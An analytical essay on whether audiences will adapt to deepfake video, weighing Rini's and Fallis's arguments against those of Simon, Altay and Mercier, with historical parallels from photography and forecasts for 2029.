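- **Attention is limited.** Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that a false story has no effect until somebody sees it, and that reaching people costs more than making the content. This is a good answer to the worry about volume. It doesn't help the accountant who receives one convincing video call from a fake boss.
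- **Honest publishers want viewers to recognise their work.** Mosseri thinks it will be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". A provenance mark would then resemble a film cut, since its makers would want people to understand it and would have a reason to keep it stable. Forgers would try to copy it, so it would have to be hard to copy, like a banknote.

The last reply seems the most promising to me, though it helps people identify sources rather than spot fakes by eye.

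Better training in spotting fakes also can't prevent the harm done by videos that viewers already know are fake. In January 2018, someone asked an online forum for a fake sexual video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov. Rini quotes the person as writing, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done." Experiments on labelled deepfakes suggest that such a video could have damaged his reputation even if viewers knew it was fake.

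### Will trust in recordings suffer lasting damage?

Rini calls recordings a "backstop" to testimony, meaning that they stand behind what people say and catch its errors. President Nixon spent months denying that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the investigation. He resigned within weeks. Recordings also work as a deterrent, because someone who may be on camera has a reason to tell the truth. Her argument goes roughly like this:

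1. The possibility of a recording keeps people more honest about public events.
2. It does so because people treat a recording as better evidence than somebody's word.
3. Public disputes over fakes will lead people to distrust recordings in general.
4. People won't be able to restore that trust, or find a substitute for it, without serious trouble.

Recordings plausibly keep people honest (premise 1), and Rini gives good examples. In 2017 President Trump hinted that there might be tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had fired. When no tapes appeared, many observers became more inclined to believe Comey. But Rini only suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became widespread, and has no figures to show that it has.

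The history of courts counts against premise 2, that a recording must outrank testimony to be useful. American courts began to ask for a witness to accompany photographs in the 1880s, which in Rini's terms demoted photographs to testimony, but courts still use them. Habgood-Coote suggests that people may check all their sources against one another, without treating any of them as the foundation.

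One of Rini's own cases fits this suggestion. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter's arm, and said no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. Rini argues that such a find would prove less in future, because fakers could produce a second angle on demand. That's right about the images, but it would still be harder to fake two camera operators from different news organisations who are willing to say they were there.

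Experiments give mixed support to the claim that disputes will spread distrust (premise 3). Viewers doubted genuine clips after seeing labelled AI ones, and a one-line warning weakened belief in a real confession. But in 2021 and 2022, politicians mostly gained nothing by calling a genuine video fake. Sorell (2022) also argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that deepfakes aren't particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation.

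Real disputes are harder to interpret than experiments. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, according to CBS News. President Trump at first suggested that the missile might not have been American, and Iran released video as evidence that it was. Viewers had good reason to ask where the video came from, but so did viewers of war footage in 1898, and asking doesn't mean that video has stopped counting as evidence.

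The prediction that people won't recover (premise 4) is the weakest part of the argument because similar predictions have often failed. People went on using photographs as evidence after three such warnings. After Mumler's hearing in 1869, the New York *World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1897 the *New-York Tribune* announced that trust in photography had "burst", according to Domus' *Should we really be afraid of deepfakes?* (2024). A 1985 magazine cover declared that digital retouching was the end of photography "as evidence of anything".

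Past false alarms don't prove that the next one will be false, and Rini gives four reasons why this time may be different. Moving pictures grip people more than still ones. AI can quickly produce a new fake to answer a particular doubt, and it can produce fakes in bulk. Finally, she thinks photographs stayed credible after Photoshop because people could check them against video. When a 2019 photograph seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger on stage, for example, a journalist looked for a video of the event. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," she says in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she isn't sure there is another ledge below video.

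The dates don't fit well with the idea that video preserved trust in photographs. In 1869 there was no film to check a photograph against. In the 1990s, when Photoshop was spreading, few people carried a video camera, so most photographs still had no matching video. The rarity of fakes probably did more to preserve trust. Rini's argument about speed and volume is stronger, since the *World* faced nothing comparable. The philosopher Barbara Savedoff, whom Rini quotes, predicted more cautiously in 2000 that faith in photographs would weaken if altered ones became as common as unaltered ones. Nobody knows how close video is to that point.

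### How much less a video tells us

Fallis's argument depends less on how people feel about video. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains it with an example about snakes. Some harmless king snakes look like venomous coral snakes, so where both live, their shared pattern is a less reliable sign of venom. Likewise, a video is weaker evidence that an event happened if convincing fakes are also in circulation.

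The size of the loss depends on how likely a fake is to appear. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an official took a bribe. If he did, there is a 20 per cent chance that a video of it surfaces. If he didn't, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone circulates a convincing fake. Seeing a video should then raise the probability that he took the bribe from 1 to 67 per cent. If cheap tools raise the chance of a fake to 2 per cent, the same video should raise it only to 9 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

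The logic is hard to dispute, but we can't tell from it how large the loss is or how long it will last. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, also uses animal signals, and argues that deepfakes may produce more false positives while the threat to knowledge stays negligible. The loss also differs from source to source. If a broadcaster checks its footage as well as it did before, its clips can carry about as much information as ever.

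The snake comparison leaves out two differences that affect learning. A predator that mistakes a coral snake for a king snake may get bitten and, if it survives, learn from the mistake, whereas a viewer who believes a fake usually feels no consequence. But a viewer can ask where a clip came from, which a predator can't do with a snake.

### Does this repeat the officials' mistake?

Simon, Altay and Mercier suggest that panics about new media may rest on a mistaken belief that people are gullible. They attribute this belief partly to the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. Colonial officials made a similar mistake about villagers. This criticism is fair against anyone who predicts mass deception without evidence.

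It doesn't fit Rini or Fallis nearly as well. Rini mainly worries about too much doubt, and she doesn't exempt herself. She writes that she would seriously doubt a tape of Trump colluding with Russian agents, even though she is no admirer of his. Fallis's argument is about how much evidence a video provides, so it applies to careful and careless viewers alike.

Still, like the officials, Rini predicts that people will cope badly before she has observed any of them try. She writes that they may become "dangerously credulous, or perhaps reactively paranoid". She allows that a recording might become as reliable as its maker's reputation, but she expects party loyalty to distort how people judge that reputation too. She may be right about politics, but people seem less likely to let party loyalty decide whether they believe their local station's footage of a flood.

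Researchers have measured how well people spot synthetic video and found that they are poor at it. The volunteers were often educated people who had watched video all their lives, so the claim isn't prejudice. But concluding from this that people can't learn to protect themselves in any other way would repeat the officials' mistake.

### Will people turn from images to sources?

The forecast of a move to sources also needs four premises:

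1. People have long relied on the individuals and institutions behind recordings, not on the images alone.
2. Professions have curbed faking in the past by punishing it.
3. Most people get most of their information from sources that follow such rules.
4. Viewers will notice and use the source when the image no longer helps them.

Habgood-Coote supports premise 1, that viewers have long relied on others, by comparing a camera to instruments such as thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintained it, though she may never think about them. This seems a good account of what makes a recording trustworthy, but a poorer guide to what viewers pay attention to. Most participants in the recent warning experiments cited flaws in the image when explaining how they knew a video was fake.

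Newspapers curbed photographic faking (premise 2), but slowly. In 1884 Stephen Horgan wrote that every photograph was altered "to a greater or lesser degree" before it appeared in a newspaper. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'." The historian Andie Tucher, whose work Habgood-Coote draws on, found that by the late 1890s reporters had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. News photographers followed them, but manipulation became less common only after the 1930s, about half a century after Horgan's remark. The rules also worked on people who had editors and jobs to lose, which anonymous accounts do not have.

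Habgood-Coote was also reassured by how bad most deepfakes were. He called them "superbly janky" and cited one from 2022 in which the Ukrainian president's head sat off-centre on his neck. That reassurance no longer holds after the 2026 tests, but his history of newspapers doesn't depend on it.

There is decent evidence that most people in rich democracies mainly use established news sources (premise 3). Simon, Altay and Mercier say misleading content is so rare there that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance toward misleading content. For example, if 10 of every 1,000 items people read are misleading, a 1 per cent gain for the other 990 adds about ten readings. Readership of the misleading items would have to double to match that. Simon, Altay and Mercier admit they have less data on other countries.

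Early evidence supports their view. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that generative AI had not had the outsized effects predicted. This doesn't settle the argument with Rini, because people can become more doubtful of genuine footage even when an election goes ahead much as usual.

Simon, Altay and Mercier are less convincing when they say that the liar's dividend doesn't depend on the technology. If people in the experiments of 2021 and 2022 resisted claims that a video was fake because they thought video was hard to fake, better technology could well increase the dividend.

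The weakest premise is that viewers will actually use the source to judge a clip (premise 4). Mosseri's advice to look at "who says something" is also ambiguous, because "who" could mean the speaker or the publisher, and a deepfake imitates the speaker. At the hearing where Altman testified, Senator Richard Blumenthal played an AI copy of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written (from Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*). A listener who trusted the remarks because they seemed to come from the senator would have been mistaken. It is more useful to ask who published the clip, but Harris notes that trolls and bots can fake that too by posing as ordinary people, and that a credible outlet may publish a deepfake by accident.

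### How long each ability took

| Ability | How long learning took | Quality of the evidence | What it implies for synthetic video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture recognition | No lessons for most pictures, a short prompt for some adults | Good: several controlled studies | Viewers have nothing new to learn |
| Following editing conventions | Unknown, but probably more than one session of short clips | Fair: careful tests of small groups, with nobody followed over time | Experienced viewers already do it, and fakers can exploit it |
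| Knowing that an image is not the thing itself | Several years in childhood, with no sign that adults in 1896 needed any time | Good for children, thin for adults | Adults have nothing new to learn |
| Telling staged film from a record of events | About ten years for children to judge factual television like adults, but some fakes fooled adults for decades | Fair for children, weak for adults, because nobody measured belief in the hoaxes | Viewers will probably stay poor at this without outside information |
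| Deciding which sources to believe | About 20 years for a rule in American courts, about 50 for newspapers, unknown for the public | Fair for institutions, very thin for viewers | Institutions will probably move before the public does |

The abilities that people learned quickly, according to the table, are ones that viewers of synthetic video already have. For the two abilities they still need, the learning times are either long or unknown. A forecaster who predicts that people will soon cope with deepfakes because they "learned to read film" quickly is applying the times for the abilities at the top of the table to those at the bottom.

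The long time estimates may be too pessimistic. Courts and newspapers had to invent their rules in the nineteenth century and can now adapt them. News of a fake also travels much faster than it did in 1871. But the correction may not reach the people who saw the fake, so audiences won't necessarily learn faster.

### What to expect by the end of 2029

The percentages below are judgements, not calculations. Each one assumes that the condition in the first column holds.

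| If | Then, by the end of 2029 | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators keep improving and viewers rarely learn of their mistakes | Discernment (d′) stays below 1 for untrained adults judging silent, unsourced clips from that year's leading generators | 80% | Two tests with at least 500 people each find a d′ of 1 or more |
| Leading generators stop improving for two years | Discernment on new clips from those generators rises by at least 0.2 | 55% | A repeat test with similar people finds a smaller rise or none |
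| Synthetic video stays common | People wrongly call more real clips fake than they did in 2026 | 65% | A similar group judges the DF26 clips and wrongly doubts 24 per cent of the real ones or fewer |
| Synthetic video stays common | Politicians gain support by falsely calling a genuine video fake | 65% | A repeat of the 2022 experiment again finds mostly no gain |
| Established broadcasters keep checking their footage | Viewers still believe at least 70 per cent of genuine clips from a broadcaster they trust | 80% | Large tests in several countries find a lower share |
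| Platforms show provenance beside each clip | A publisher's name affects trust more than it does now | 60% | The same experiment, run now and again in 2029, finds no increase |
| Platforms don't show provenance | A publisher's name affects trust more than it does now | 35% | The same experiment finds a clear increase |

The forecast for discernment deserves the most confidence because recent tests measure discernment directly. In most of them, d′ was well below 1, and it reached 1 only in one test of trained students. Even if generators stopped improving, discernment would be only slightly more likely than not to rise, because viewers would still get little feedback.

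General doubt is more likely to grow than to shrink, because people can pick it up from a few clips or a single warning. But it could level off if most of the synthetic video people see is obvious and harmless. The forecast about trusted broadcasters distinguishes growing doubt from the collapse Rini fears. If viewers came to reject genuine footage even from outlets they trust, her account would look much more plausible than it does now.

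Reliance on sources is the hardest to forecast. Courts and newspapers changed because people in them could lose a case or a job. Someone scrolling through videos has little to lose by believing one and won't often look for its origin, so the forecast depends heavily on whether platforms show it beside the clip.
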